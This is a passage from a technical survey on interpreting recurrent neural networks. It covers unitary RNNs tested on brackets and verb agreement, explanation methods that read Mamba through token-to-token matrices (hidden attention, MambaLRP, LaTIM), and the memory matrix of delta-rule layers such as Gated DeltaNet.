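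Word order makes no difference here, because the two angles simply add up. That changes with a third dimension. Suppose one word turns the first axis onto the second and leaves the third alone, while another turns the second axis onto the third and leaves the first alone. From the state (1, 0, 0), reading them in this order leads to (0, 0, 1), and reading them in the opposite order leads to (0, 1, 0). In a state with an even number n of entries, each word's matrix consists of n/2 rotations in planes at right angles to one another. (The exponential never gives a mirror reflection, so the swap in the earlier toy model is out of reach.)

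Orthogonal matrices preserve inner products, because (Qh)ᵀ(Qs) = hᵀQᵀQs = hᵀs, and therefore distances. If two texts lead to different states, reading the same continuation after both keeps the states exactly as far apart. If the last word is known, multiplying the state by the transpose of that word's matrix recovers the previous state. In two dimensions, this means rotating back by θ. Bernardy and Lappin conclude that the network loses no information over time and should therefore do well on tasks that need a long memory.

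### A product without contributions

The URN has no added vector b_t, so unrolling its recurrence leaves a single term:

h_t = Q_t Q_(t−1) … Q_1 h_0

The starting state h_0 is (1, 0, …, 0) for every text, so all the information about what the network has read is in the matrices. Because the state is a product rather than a sum, it can't be split into contributions from single words, like the contributions that explained "annual reve" in the ISAN.

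The two-dimensional example shows the problem with assigning each word its own addition. Suppose the readout returns the first number of the state, which starts at 1. The 60-degree word alone would lower it by 0.5, and the 30-degree word alone would lower it by 0.13. Together they lower it by 1, and the remaining 0.37 can't be attributed to either word alone. One can define a word's addition as the change it makes to the state, (Q − I)h, but this change depends on all the preceding words, as in an ordinary recurrent network.

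Bernardy and Lappin study the matrices instead. Their simplest measure, the average effect, is the sum of the squared entries of Q − I. Dividing it by n gives the average squared distance by which the word moves a random state of length 1. A rotation through θ in one plane adds 4(1 − cos θ) to the sum, which is 2 for 60 degrees and 8 for a half turn. They also list the angles of a word's rotations, which they call its signature, and compare the planes in which different words rotate the state. They measure the distance between two words by the sum of the squared differences between their matrices, which equals the average effect of undoing one word's rotation and then applying the other's. All these measures also work for phrases, since a phrase is also represented by a matrix.

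The effects, angles and distances are more reliable than the vector lengths in the ISAN, which depended on the coordinates that training happened to produce. The average effect equals 2(n − trace Q), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and a change of basis doesn't alter the trace. But the average weights all possible states equally, so a word could have a large average effect by rotating planes in which the state never lies when the network reads real text.

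### Brackets that cancel

Strings with five types of bracket, such as "{([])}<>", gave the clearest results. Bernardy and Lappin trained networks to predict the next character on 102,400 random strings of 20 characters, with brackets nested at most three deep. They tested the networks on 5,120 strings nested up to ten deep, counting only whether the network chose the right type for each closing bracket. Always choosing the same type would give the right answer 20% of the time. They sorted the results by the number of "attractors", which are opening brackets of the wrong type between a bracket and its partner. In "{()}", the round bracket is an attractor for the curly pair.

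With a state of 50 numbers, the URN stayed accurate and even improved as the number of attractors rose to nine. A network of the same size with unrestricted matrices got steadily worse, and its loss was 1.529, compared with 1.472 for the URN. This network could have learned orthogonal matrices too, but it didn't. It had one free matrix per symbol and no added vectors, which is the form of the ISAN that Foerster's group found hard to train, so it may have been a rather weak baseline.

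*Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax* (Bernardy and Lappin, 2022) compared the URN with an LSTM at 8, 16 and 32 units. The LSTM generally had the lower test loss at the same size, so it was better at predicting the exact next character. The LSTM was almost perfect on adjacent pairs such as "[]" and did worst with three or four attractors, while the URN was weakest with few attractors and nearly perfect with many.

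The paper compares the models overall by their highest error rate at any number of attractors, and the URN's was the lowest. An average over all closing brackets would have favored the URN less, because short pairs are much more common than long ones in strings of this length.

The matrices explain the URN's strong results. Bernardy and Lappin studied a version where only the first three rows and columns of S can be nonzero, so each bracket turns at most three planes. This limits the average effect to at most 24.

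| String | Average effect |
|---|---|
| ( | 14.79 |
| ) | 14.85 |
| | 0.06 |
| { | 13.98 |
| } | 14.07 |
| {} | 0.07 |

Each bracket moves the state a long way, but a matching pair hardly moves it because the closing bracket's matrix is nearly the inverse of the opening bracket's. After "{()", the state is almost back where it was after "{". The pairs in a longer insertion also cancel, from the innermost outwards, which is why the number of brackets in between does so little harm.

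The product of two matrices has the same trace in either order, so the ill-formed string ")(" must have the same average effect as "()", 0.06. Reading it therefore leaves the state nearly unchanged, and the network keeps almost no record of the mistake. The tests could not have revealed this because they used only well-formed strings.

The analysis is incomplete. After "{([", the state is the product of three rotations, and the readout has to recover from it that "]" must come next. Bernardy and Lappin show that "(" and "[" partly turn the same planes. On their scale, where 2 means that two planes coincide and 0 that they are at right angles, one pair of planes scores 1.73. But they don't explain how the readout identifies the last open bracket. The high accuracy with many attractors also doesn't show whether the network can distinguish many open brackets, because in a string of ten pairs,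 a pair with nine attractors must be the outermost one, so nothing else is open when it closes. They say that the network is most confused deep inside a nested structure.

### Crossing dependencies

Some languages have dependencies that cross instead of nesting. In one Swiss German construction, a series of nouns comes first and the verbs that govern them follow in the same order. Linguists reduce this to strings of the form aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, such as "aabccd", which have as many c's as a's and as many d's as b's. A URN could track both counts by using opposite rotations for a and c in one plane and opposite rotations for b and d in another.

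In the same comparison with the LSTM, Bernardy and Lappin drew 51,200 training strings with m + n below 8 and 5,120 test strings with m + n below 10. Most of these strings are repeats, because at most 36 different strings satisfy the first condition and 55 the second. About two thirds of the test strings therefore also occur in the training set. The best networks got fewer than 10% of the test strings wrong, but both architectures made errors on strings longer than any in the training set.

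The LSTM had the lower loss at every size and generally made fewer errors at the new lengths, though it got worse with more units while the URN got better. At 8 units, the LSTM had 1,218 parameters and the URN had 370, so comparing them at the same number of units favours the LSTM.

Bernardy and Lappin point out that the URN made fewer errors for a given training loss. With 32 units, it got fewer than 40% of the strings wrong while its training loss was still as high as 1, whereas the LSTM's errors fell sharply only at a loss of about 0.7. They take this as a sign that the URN is biased towards the right kind of pattern, but a user would still prefer the network that makes fewer errors after training. Bernardy and Lappin published no analysis of the matrices from this experiment, so it is unknown whether the URN counted with separate planes or did something else.

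### Subject–verb agreement and a correction

The most important test was of verb agreement in real English. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "cabinet", called the attractor. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg made this a benchmark in 2016. A network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. Bernardy and Lappin used 1.7 million sentences from Wikipedia, 90% of them for training, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Their URN had 50 units and the three-row restriction on S, which reduces the numbers stored per word from 1,225 to 144 and so partly solves the ISAN's vocabulary problem.

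In the first paper, they reported that the URN solved the task, with an error rate well under 1% and no decline at up to 12 attractors. The abstract claimed "rule like perfect accuracy". This was wrong. In a footnote to *Unitary Recurrent Networks*, a book chapter from 2023, they explain that they had made an error in handling the training set. The corrected URN does worse than the LSTM of Linzen and colleagues, and its accuracy falls as attractors are added. Another passage in the same chapter still claims that URNs can surpass the state of the art on this kind of task. (They had made no effort to tune the network, so the corrected result may not be the best a URN can do.)

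They then analysed the word matrices, and in the chapter they added a new measure. The task has only two possible answers, so only a two-dimensional part of the state directly affects the prediction. Restricting a word's matrix to this part gives four values. The first describes how the word affects the feature most relevant to the verb's number. A value near 1 means that the word leaves this feature unchanged, and lower values go with a stronger influence.

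| Word or phrase | Average effect | Action on the number feature |
|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| in | 4.62 | 0.94 |
| have | 4.62 | 0.78 |
| are | 6.25 | 0.53 |
| the key | 4.34 | 0.94 |
| the keys | 5.32 | 0.46 |
| the keys to the cabinet | 11.85 | 0.46 |

Some of these results look right. "In" and "have" move the state equally far, but only "have" changes the number feature much. Adding "to the cabinet" to "the keys" more than doubles the phrase's average effect but leaves its effect on the number feature unchanged, as correct agreement requires. The singular "the key" has little effect, perhaps because the network is already biased towards the singular.

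The distance between two noun matrices mostly reflects whether the nouns have the same grammatical number. Bernardy and Lappin put the boundary at 7.5, with same-number pairs below it and different-number pairs above it. This holds for 42 of the 45 pairs in their table. One exception is "world" and "articles", which differ in number but are only 7.32 apart. The average effect is less informative. Words that matter for agreement tend to have larger effects, but the comma has the largest of any common token, at 8.35, which they do not explain.

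The correction also affects how much we can learn from these analyses. The chapter reports the same average effects and noun distances as the 2022 paper, and Bernardy and Lappin don't say whether the training error affected the network that produced them. They read these figures as confirming their account both in 2022, when they claimed near-perfect accuracy, and in 2023, when they called the accuracy unimpressive. If the same figures fit a network that has mastered agreement and one that hasn't, they describe the matrices but don't show whether or why the network fails. The bracket analysis is much more informative because it identifies the operation that produces the right answers.

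### Which kind of compositionality

The claim of strict compositionality is true, but it may mean less than it seems to. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues examined it in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), which uses category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, to compare the interpretability of different models. They define a "sequence model" as one that assigns a process to each word and runs the processes in order. A URN fits this definition, and so does an ordinary recurrent network, whose processes are nonlinear functions. In both, combining any neighbouring words first gives the same result.

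Bernardy and Lappin agree that an LSTM can be described this way, but they consider the description useless because the combined function for a phrase has no compact form. In a URN, an n-by-n matrix can always represent that function, so an analyst can store and compare phrases.

Linguists usually take compositionality to mean that the meaning of an expression depends on its parts and on how the grammar combines them. In a URN, phrases are just strings, so "to the" is as much a unit as "the keys", and "old men and women" has one matrix whether or not the women are old. Tull and colleagues note that this insensitivity to grouping is characteristic of sequence models but not of other structured models of language. A URN may still learn something about syntax, as the bracket network did, but its compositionality doesn't guarantee that.

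They consider the URN only partly interpretable. Each word's matrix has a clear role as the meaning of that word, but the state space is only vaguely a "meaning space". Making the matrices small and easy to store would make the URN more interpretable, in their sense, only if each dimension of the state stood for something specific. By default it doesn't, since rotating all the coordinates of a URN leaves its predictions unchanged.

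This condition seems too strict to me as a general test of understanding, because in the bracket result the near-cancellation of "(" and ")" explains the network's behaviour without giving any dimension a meaning. Tull and colleagues allow for explanations that rest on equations between a model's components, and "a matching pair equals the identity" looks like a good example.

### A memory that cannot forget

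To forget something, a network must bring states that differ only in that respect closer together. No orthogonal matrix can do this. If two articles differ only in their first word, their states are as far apart after a thousand words as they were after one. The network can rotate the difference into directions that the readout ignores, but a later word may rotate it back, and 50 dimensions leave limited room to store old material where it won't interfere. In running text, it would be useful for a full stop to clear away much of the previous sentence, but a URN can't do this. Small errors also persist, such as the slight rotation that each matched pair of brackets leaves behind.

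In *Gated Orthogonal Recurrent Units*, Jing, Gulcehre and colleagues (2017) had already found experimentally that orthogonal and unitary networks cannot forget, and added gates so that they could. The gated network outperformed LSTMs, GRUs and ungated unitary networks on several tests of long-term memory. But a gate that shrinks part of the state removes the guarantee that distances stay the same, and much of the simple algebra that Bernardy and Lappin rely on no longer holds.

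The URN can also keep information without being able to use it. The grammatical number of "keys" is still in the URN's state when the verb arrives, however many words come in between, yet the corrected network often gets the verb wrong. The readout is a fixed affine map, so it can recover the number only if the intervening words have left it in the right directions. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reports that unitary and orthogonal networks do well on synthetic tasks, but that their results on wider benchmarks vary.

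The URNs in these experiments were also tiny. The bracket and crossing-dependency networks that competed with the LSTM had between 370 and about 6,300 parameters, and the agreement network had a state of only 50 numbers. Computing a full matrix exponential for each word takes a lot of computation. Bernardy and Lappin tried two faster ways of building unitary matrices but got much worse results, possibly because those methods had worked in networks with a nonlinear function between steps. In their comparison with the LSTM, they describe the URN's behaviour as "in principle, amenable to analysis". They carried out a good part of that analysis for the bracket network, but for English they mostly measured the matrices. A larger URN would have many more planes to account for.

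Later researchers have used rotations for other reasons. The chapter ends by suggesting that URNs could run on quantum computers, whose basic operations are unitary matrices. In *Quantum Recurrent Architectures for Text Classification* (2024), Xu, Clark and colleagues built recurrent networks whose hidden state is a quantum state, although these networks encode the input with a nonlinear map. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (2025) brings the skew-symmetric construction into state space models, the family that includes Mamba, and lets the current input smoothly control how fast the state rotates. Its stated aims are to let such models compute more and to keep training stable at scale. They do not include transparency, which motivated Bernardy and Lappin.

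## Reading Mamba through its token-to-token matrices

Foerster's group, like Bernardy and Lappin, designed their networks so that people could interpret the matrices. Mamba's designers wanted speed, but since 2024 several groups have tried to interpret its matrices too. If they succeed, there will be much less reason to build networks specially for interpretability.

### From state space models to Mamba

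Engineers use state space models to describe systems such as electrical circuits, in which an input acts on a hidden state and the state determines the output. These models run in continuous time. Applying them to a sequence requires choosing a step size Δ, the time between one input and the next, which turns the model into a linear recurrence. S4, a layer from 2021 that made the idea popular in machine learning, uses the same transition matrix at every step. This makes training fast, but the layer can't retain a name for longer than a filler word. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, removes this limit by computing a separate step size from each token.

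A Mamba layer works on D channels side by side. In one channel, the input at each position is a single number x_t and the state h_t has N numbers:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t, with A_t = exp(Δ_t A) and B_t = Δ_t b_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here A without a subscript is a learned diagonal matrix with negative entries, so every diagonal entry of A_t lies between 0 and 1. The layer computes Δ_t, b_t and C_t from its input at position t, using all the channels. A large step Δ_t erases much of the old state and gives the new input a large weight, while a step close to zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

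### Query, decay and key

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, who wrote *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this recurrence and found that the input x_j enters the output at position i with the weight

α(i, j) = C_i (A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1)) B_j

These weights form the channel's token-to-token matrix. C_i depends on the layer's input at position i and corresponds to a transformer's query, while B_j depends on the input at position j and corresponds to the key. The product in the middle is the fraction of j's contribution that remains at position i, computed separately for each number in the state. Attention has no such factor because it compares i with j directly.

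For example, suppose a sequence has three tokens, the state is a single number, A is −1, and b is 1 for every token.

| Token | Step Δ | Fraction of old state kept | Written per unit of input | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 1 |

The weight of token 1 in the third output is 1 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 2 = 0.90. The other entries are calculated the same way.

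| Output at | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | |
| 2 | −1.81 | −0.10 | |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

If the inputs are 1, 3 and −1, the third output is 0.90 + 0.15 − 0.70 = 0.35. The matrix's entries can be negative and its rows don't add up to 1, because Mamba doesn't apply a softmax to them.

If token 2 had a step of 2 instead of 0.1, only 0.14 of the old state would remain, and the weight of token 1 in the third output would fall from 0.90 to 0.13, even though the query at 3 and the key at 1 would be unchanged. Ali and his co-authors think this sensitivity to the tokens in between may help Mamba use continuous stretches of context. Their example is counting the consecutive 1s that end at the current position. One Mamba channel can do this by resetting its state to zero at every 0. A single attention head working with one number per token can't,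 because it gives the same output after 0, 1, 1 as after 1, 0, 1, and the correct counts are 2 and 1. The proof somewhat favors Mamba, because it lets A_t be exactly 0, which the exponential only approaches, and leaves out the position information that real transformers receive.

In S4 and other models with a fixed transition matrix, the token-to-token matrix is the same for every text, so it can't explain why the model treated one text differently from another. These matrices became interesting to read only once they depended on the input.

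### Thousands of matrices per layer

A transformer layer has one attention matrix per head, while a Mamba layer has one per channel. The numbers in a channel's state don't interact, so each channel's matrix is a sum of simpler matrices, one for each number. The smallest Vision Mamba, a version for images, has 384 channels per layer, and a transformer of comparable size has 3 heads. With the usual state of 16 numbers per channel, a Vision Mamba layer has 6,144 of these simpler matrices, compared with 3 attention matrices in the transformer layer.

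The matrices within a Mamba layer are related, because all the layer's channels share the same b and C. The channels differ only in their step sizes and in A, which determine how strongly they write and how quickly they forget. Still, there are too many matrices to look through individually. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) counts 48 layers with 1,024 channels each in a Mamba with 370 million parameters. That comes to about 49,000 matrices for a single text, even after each channel's simpler matrices are added together.

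Ali's group therefore combined Mamba's token-to-token matrices into one using attention rollout, a method for transformers. They averaged the channel matrices in each layer and added the identity matrix, because each layer's input is added to its output, so every token also passes straight through. Then they multiplied the resulting matrices across layers. In an image classifier, the row for the position used to make the prediction gives one relevance score per image patch, and these scores form a heat map.

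Averaging over channels loses a lot of information. If a token enters one channel with weight 0.9 and another with −0.9, its average weight is zero, although later layers receive both values and may use them. Averaging before multiplying the layers' matrices can also show paths that don't exist. If a token leaves one layer only through channels that the next layer doesn't use, the product of the averages will still show a connection.

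The group also built Mamba-Attribution, a version that depends on the class being explained. It multiplies each layer's averaged matrix by an averaged gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if the layer's output changed slightly. It then keeps only the positive products and combines the layers.

### Deleting pixels and outlining objects

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf tested the maps by blacking out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and averaging the model's accuracy over that range. If a map is good, accuracy should fall sharply when the most relevant pixels are blacked out first and slowly when the least relevant are. They also compared the maps with outlines of the object in each photograph, counting the pixels that a map put on the correct side of the outline. They ran both tests on a small Vision Mamba and a small vision transformer. All figures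 are percentages, and "raw" means the matrices were averaged over layers instead of multiplied.

| Map | Model | Accuracy, most relevant deleted first | Accuracy, least relevant deleted first | Pixels on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Mamba | 17.3 | 34.0 | 67.6 |
| Raw | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 59.7 |
| Rollout | Mamba | 18.8 | 41.9 | 71.0 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 66.8 |
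| Attribution | Mamba | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3 |

The order of deletion clearly matters for Mamba, so its matrices contain information about what the model relies on. The group warned against using the scores to call either model more explainable than the other. Mamba's accuracy is lower in most of the deletion tests whichever pixels are deleted first, perhaps because black patches disturb it more. The accuracy gap between the two orders of deletion is a fairer measure. For rollout, the gap is about 23 points in both models. For attribution, it is still 23 points in Mamba but 33 in the transformer, so adding the gradient helped the transformer considerably but Mamba hardly at all.

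The outline test is weaker evidence, because a map scores well if it marks the object, whether or not the model used the object. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map of what the classifier used would mark the water and score badly.

In a smaller test on film reviews, the group deleted or restored words in order of relevance. Mamba-Attribution did about as well as the corresponding method on BERT, an older transformer, and marked fewer words. In one negative review, for example, it marked the rating of 1 out of 10.

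### Convolution, activation and gate

The weights α(i, j) describe only the recurrence, which is one part of a Mamba layer. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token's input with those of the few tokens before it, and the layer applies the SiLU activation function to the result. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies the output at each position by a gate, which it computes from the layer's input in a separate branch.

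These parts can greatly change the matrix. In the three-token example, suppose the convolution replaces each input with the average of itself and the one before. If we ignore the activation, the last row changes from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.70 to 0.47, 0.37 and 0.35. Token 2's entry rises from 0.05 to 0.37 because token 2 now makes up half of what the recurrence receives at position 3. If the gate at position 3 were 0.01, the whole row would also shrink a hundredfold, and the layer would pass on almost nothing from any of the three tokens, despite the large entries in the first matrix.

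The same three researchers repaired this a few months later. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write the layer as a product of four matrices:

H = W′ α Z M

M is the convolution written as a matrix, with shifted copies of its weights in the rows. W′ is diagonal and holds the gate values. Z represents the SiLU activation, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1. One can put these sigmoid values on the diagonal of Z and treat the rest as linear. Mamba-2, the 2024 successor, also normalises its output, which adds one more diagonal matrix. The formula omits the linear maps at the start and end of the layer because they mix channels, not tokens.

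For a given text, multiplying H by the input exactly reproduces the computation the formula covers, with the gate and sigmoid fixed at their values for that text.

The construction also works for other recurrent layers with gates. Griffin, from Google DeepMind, has a linear recurrence between a convolution and a gate, so its matrix has nearly the same form. The recurrent language model RWKV divides its weights by their sum, which makes them look even more like attention. Wolf and his co-authors leave out one RWKV operation, which mixes neighbouring tokens. They report that the fuller matrices explained Mamba better than their own earlier ones did, on both images and text. For the other architectures, they report results competitive with the best methods for transformers.

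### Sending the output score backwards

*MambaLRP* (Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation instead of using token-to-token matrices. This older method starts from the output score and works back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until every input has a share of the score. MambaLRP does not average over channels, and it covers the parts of the network that the first matrices left out.

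The inputs' shares should add up to the score. Multiplying each input by the gradient of the score, a common shortcut, does not ensure this when a network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, as Mamba does in many places. Suppose a layer multiplies x by a gate that also equals x. For x = 3 the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so the shortcut gives 18. Holding the gate constant at 3 gives a gradient of 3 and the correct total of 9.

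Jafari's group checked whether the totals matched the output score on a Mamba with 130 million parameters that classified the sentiment of sentences, and on a Vision Mamba that classified photographs. The gradient shortcut's totals were far from the score. Their own method's totals were close, and they traced the remaining difference to constant terms in the linear and convolution layers that belong to no input. This is a useful but modest check on the arithmetic, since dividing the score equally among all the words would also pass it.

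*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP's maps with recordings of where people looked in photographs of birds, photographs of faces and chest X-rays. Its measures include the overlap between the human and model maps, from 0 to 1, and their pixel-by-pixel correlation. On birds, Vision Mamba had an overlap of 0.34 and a correlation of 0.13, while a convolutional network with its own explanation method had 0.61 and 0.74. On faces, Vision Mamba's correlation was slightly negative.

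On X-rays, the overlap rose to 0.82, the highest of any model, with a correlation of −0.01. Stefani's group takes this to mean that the map is right about the location but uninformative about the strength. I doubt the result shows even that the location is right. If a radiologist's gaze covers much of the image, a map that spreads its relevance almost evenly will overlap with it well but barely correlate with it. On its own, the model was also the least accurate of those tested, at 63.6% in choosing among three diagnoses, compared with 81.3% for the best transformer.

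The comparison also used a different explanation method for each architecture, so we can't tell whether a poor match is due to Mamba or to MambaLRP. Nor is human gaze a record of what the model uses. Freezing most of a transformer's parameters during training raised its overlap with the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65, while its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%.

### Keeping the channels apart until the end

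Pitorro and Treviso addressed the averaging problem with a method called LaTIM. For each pair of positions i and j, it computes the vector that token j adds to the layer's output at i, with one entry per channel, and passes that vector through the gate and the final linear map. It reduces the vector to a single number only after these steps, in the simplest version by taking its length. Contributions of 0.9 and −0.9 in two channels then count as about 1.27 instead of cancelling to zero. Another version, called ALTI, measures how much further the output is from zero with the token's vector than without it.

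The activation after the convolution is hard to divide among tokens because it isn't linear. If two neighbouring tokens each contribute 1, SiLU turns their total of 2 into 1.76, but applying it to each 1 separately gives 0.73, for a total of only 1.46. LaTIM applies SiLU to each token's part despite this error. The frozen sigmoid used by Wolf's group would assign 0.88 to each token, which gives the correct total. The two methods therefore divide the same output differently, and the error in the total isn't enough to tell which division better describes the tokens' roles.

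Judging which method gives the most accurate matrix requires a task where the correct matrix is known. Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mambas to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend on its original and the matrix should have a bright diagonal. They also fine-tuned pretrained models to translate German into English and compared the matrices with lists of which word translates which. The table gives average precision for copying (higher is better) and alignment error for translation with the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 (lower is better).

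| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 | Copying, Mamba-2 | Error against expert alignments | Error against automatic alignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not defined | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

LaTIM is clearly better than hidden attention, especially on Mamba-2 and in translation. Its lead over MambaLRP is less certain. The translation scores for LaTIM and hidden attention come from each method's best layer, while MambaLRP produces one map for the whole network. Against the expert alignments, the error for LaTIM's best layer is only 0.04 lower than MambaLRP's. When Pitorro and Treviso combined all the layers in a version of LaTIM that traces contributions to the final logits, the error was 0.68, worse than MambaLRP's.

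A faithful map of a translation model may also differ from any list of word pairs, since the model could find the right English word partly from the English it has already written. The copying task is a safer standard because the model can find the answer only in the original string.

### Forgetting, distance and eigenvalues

The middle factor of α(i, j) is the same product of eigenvalues that Rickenbach and colleagues use as a measure of memory. They trained six kinds of model, including Mamba-2 and softmax attention, on tasks with different memory demands and looked at how the eigenvalues were distributed. Models that did well on tasks needing long memory had many eigenvalues near 1, while the distribution had peaks near 0 when the model had to pick out a few specific items.

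Changing the model's architecture also changed its eigenvalues. On a task where the model reads key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key, Mamba-2 needed two layers. The first mostly preserved memory, and the second forgot selectively. With a short convolution before the recurrence, one layer was enough, and its eigenvalues moved towards 0. This is good evidence that the convolution, which the original hidden attention leaves out, provides part of the model's memory.

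Rickenbach's group also suggested that the eigenvalue at a token could measure that token's importance. In images that a variant of attention had classified correctly, masking pixels with eigenvalues near 1 caused about five times as many errors as masking the same number of pixels with low eigenvalues. They didn't run this test on Mamba, and the formula suggests that the result shouldn't be assumed to hold there. The eigenvalue at token j scales what came before j and doesn't appear in j's own weight. In Mamba, a low eigenvalue also goes with a large step, which means the token is written strongly into the state. In the example, token 1 has the lowest of the three eigenvalues, 0.14, but the greatest weight in the third output.

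Because no eigenvalue exceeds 1, we would expect Mamba to favour recent tokens. Ali's group found something like this in Vision Mamba, which classifies an image using the output at an extra position in the sequence of image patches. Averaged over the test set, the patches nearest to that position had the most influence on it, whether it was in the middle or at an end of the sequence, even though moving it doesn't change which parts of a photograph matter.

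Pitorro and Treviso saw a similar weakness in text. They gave pretrained Mamba-2 models a passage with several keys and asked for the number belonging to one of them. The models did worse when the right key came first. In one failure, LaTIM's map showed that the model's attention was also spread over the wrong keys, while hidden attention often highlighted misleading tokens. When the models had to name the three most frequent made-up words in a passage, the contributions of repeated words faded with distance, which may be why the models often got the third word wrong. Nobody knows the correct map for these tasks, so LaTIM's explanations of the errors are plausible but untested.

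Even with the query held fixed, a token's weight in Mamba-1 can grow before it fades. The eigenvalue limit applies to each number in the state separately, but a weight adds up N of them. If a token writes 1 into a number that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and −1 into one that is multiplied by 0.5, their sum starts at 0, rises to 0.60 after three steps, and then declines. This can't happen in Mamba-2, which uses a single decay factor for all the numbers in a head's state.

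### Retraining without the activation

LaTIM's approximation error grows with depth. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, Pitorro and Treviso measured an error of 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third. They tried to remove the cause by taking out the SiLU after the convolution, then trained the model further on web text and fine-tuned it for translation.

| Activation after the convolution | Error in the last third of layers | Alignment error | Translation quality |
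|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no further training | 0.57 | 0.47 | 83.4 |
| SiLU, with further training | 0.54 | 0.46 | 83.6 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.46 | 83.3 |

Translation quality fell by 0.3 points on COMET, an automatic metric, compared with the SiLU model that had the same further training. That is a very small loss for an exact decomposition, though it was measured for only one model size and language pair. The exact decomposition didn't improve the alignments, so most of LaTIM's alignment errors must have another source. The model also keeps its output gate, its normalisation and the nonlinear computation of its step sizes, and the decomposition is exact only when their values are taken as given.

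## Reading the memory matrix of delta-rule models

Delta-rule layers can remove one stored item from memory without changing the rest, because their hidden state is a matrix that stores values under keys. A Mamba layer can only add to its memory and let it fade. Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models combine ordinary attention layers with a version of delta-rule layers called Gated DeltaNet. Knowing which token wrote which value under which key would explain a good part of how these layers remember.

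### Storing values under keys

Linear attention is the simplest memory of this type. It writes by adding the outer product of a token's value v and key k to the memory S, and reads by multiplying the memory by the token's query q:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

The outer product v kᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i times k_j. All its rows are multiples of k, so it has rank one.

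For example, suppose the layer stores the value (2, 1) under the key a = (1, 0) and the value (5, 4) under the key b = (0, 1). The memory then has the rows (2, 5) and (1, 4). Multiplying it by a returns the first column, (2, 1), and multiplying it by b returns the second, (5, 4). Each key recovers exactly its own value because the two keys have length 1 and are at right angles.

A third key has to overlap with these two. Reading with (0.6, 0.8) returns (5.2, 3.8), a mixture of both values, although the layer has written nothing under that key. If each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be at right angles to each other. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, conclude that collisions are inevitable once a text is longer than d tokens. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces this kind of memory back to Kohonen's work in 1972.

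### Erase, fade, write

Plain linear attention handles a second write under the same key badly. If the layer now writes (0, 3) under a, the memory returns (2, 4), the sum of the old value and the new one. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) proposed an update akin to the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960, which first reads what the key currently returns and then writes only the difference:

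S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The write strength β_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from its input. Rearranging the terms gives a linear recurrence:

S_t = S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here the transition matrix multiplies the state from the right because it acts on the keys. If k has length 1 and β is 1, the matrix removes everything stored along k and leaves the directions at right angles to k unchanged.

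The layer can replace one item this way, but clearing a whole memory would take many steps. Yang and her co-authors (their layer is the Gated DeltaNet of the Qwen models) therefore added a forget gate α_t between 0 and 1, which fades the entire matrix at once:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The table shows the result of the second write under a for each rule, using a write strength of 1 and a forget gate of 0.5 where the rule has one.

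| Update rule | Reading with a | Reading with b |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention: add | (2, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Mamba-2: fade, add | (1, 3.5) | (2.5, 2) |
| DeltaNet: erase, write | (0, 3) | (5, 4) |
| Gated DeltaNet: erase, fade, write | (0, 3) | (2.5, 2) |

The delta-rule update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between S k and v, so the memory can also be seen as a small linear model that the layer trains as it processes the text. If the memory already returns v for k, the error is zero and writing the pair again changes nothing.

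Yang and colleagues tested all but the first of these rules in models with 1.3 billion parameters. DeltaNet retrieved a passkey from about 8,000 tokens of text in 98.8% of cases, Gated DeltaNet in 91.8% and Mamba-2 in 30.4%. When the models had to find a number in a different kind of text, about 4,000 tokens long, DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. These results fit the idea that fading loses old items and that a memory without fading fills up with irrelevant items.

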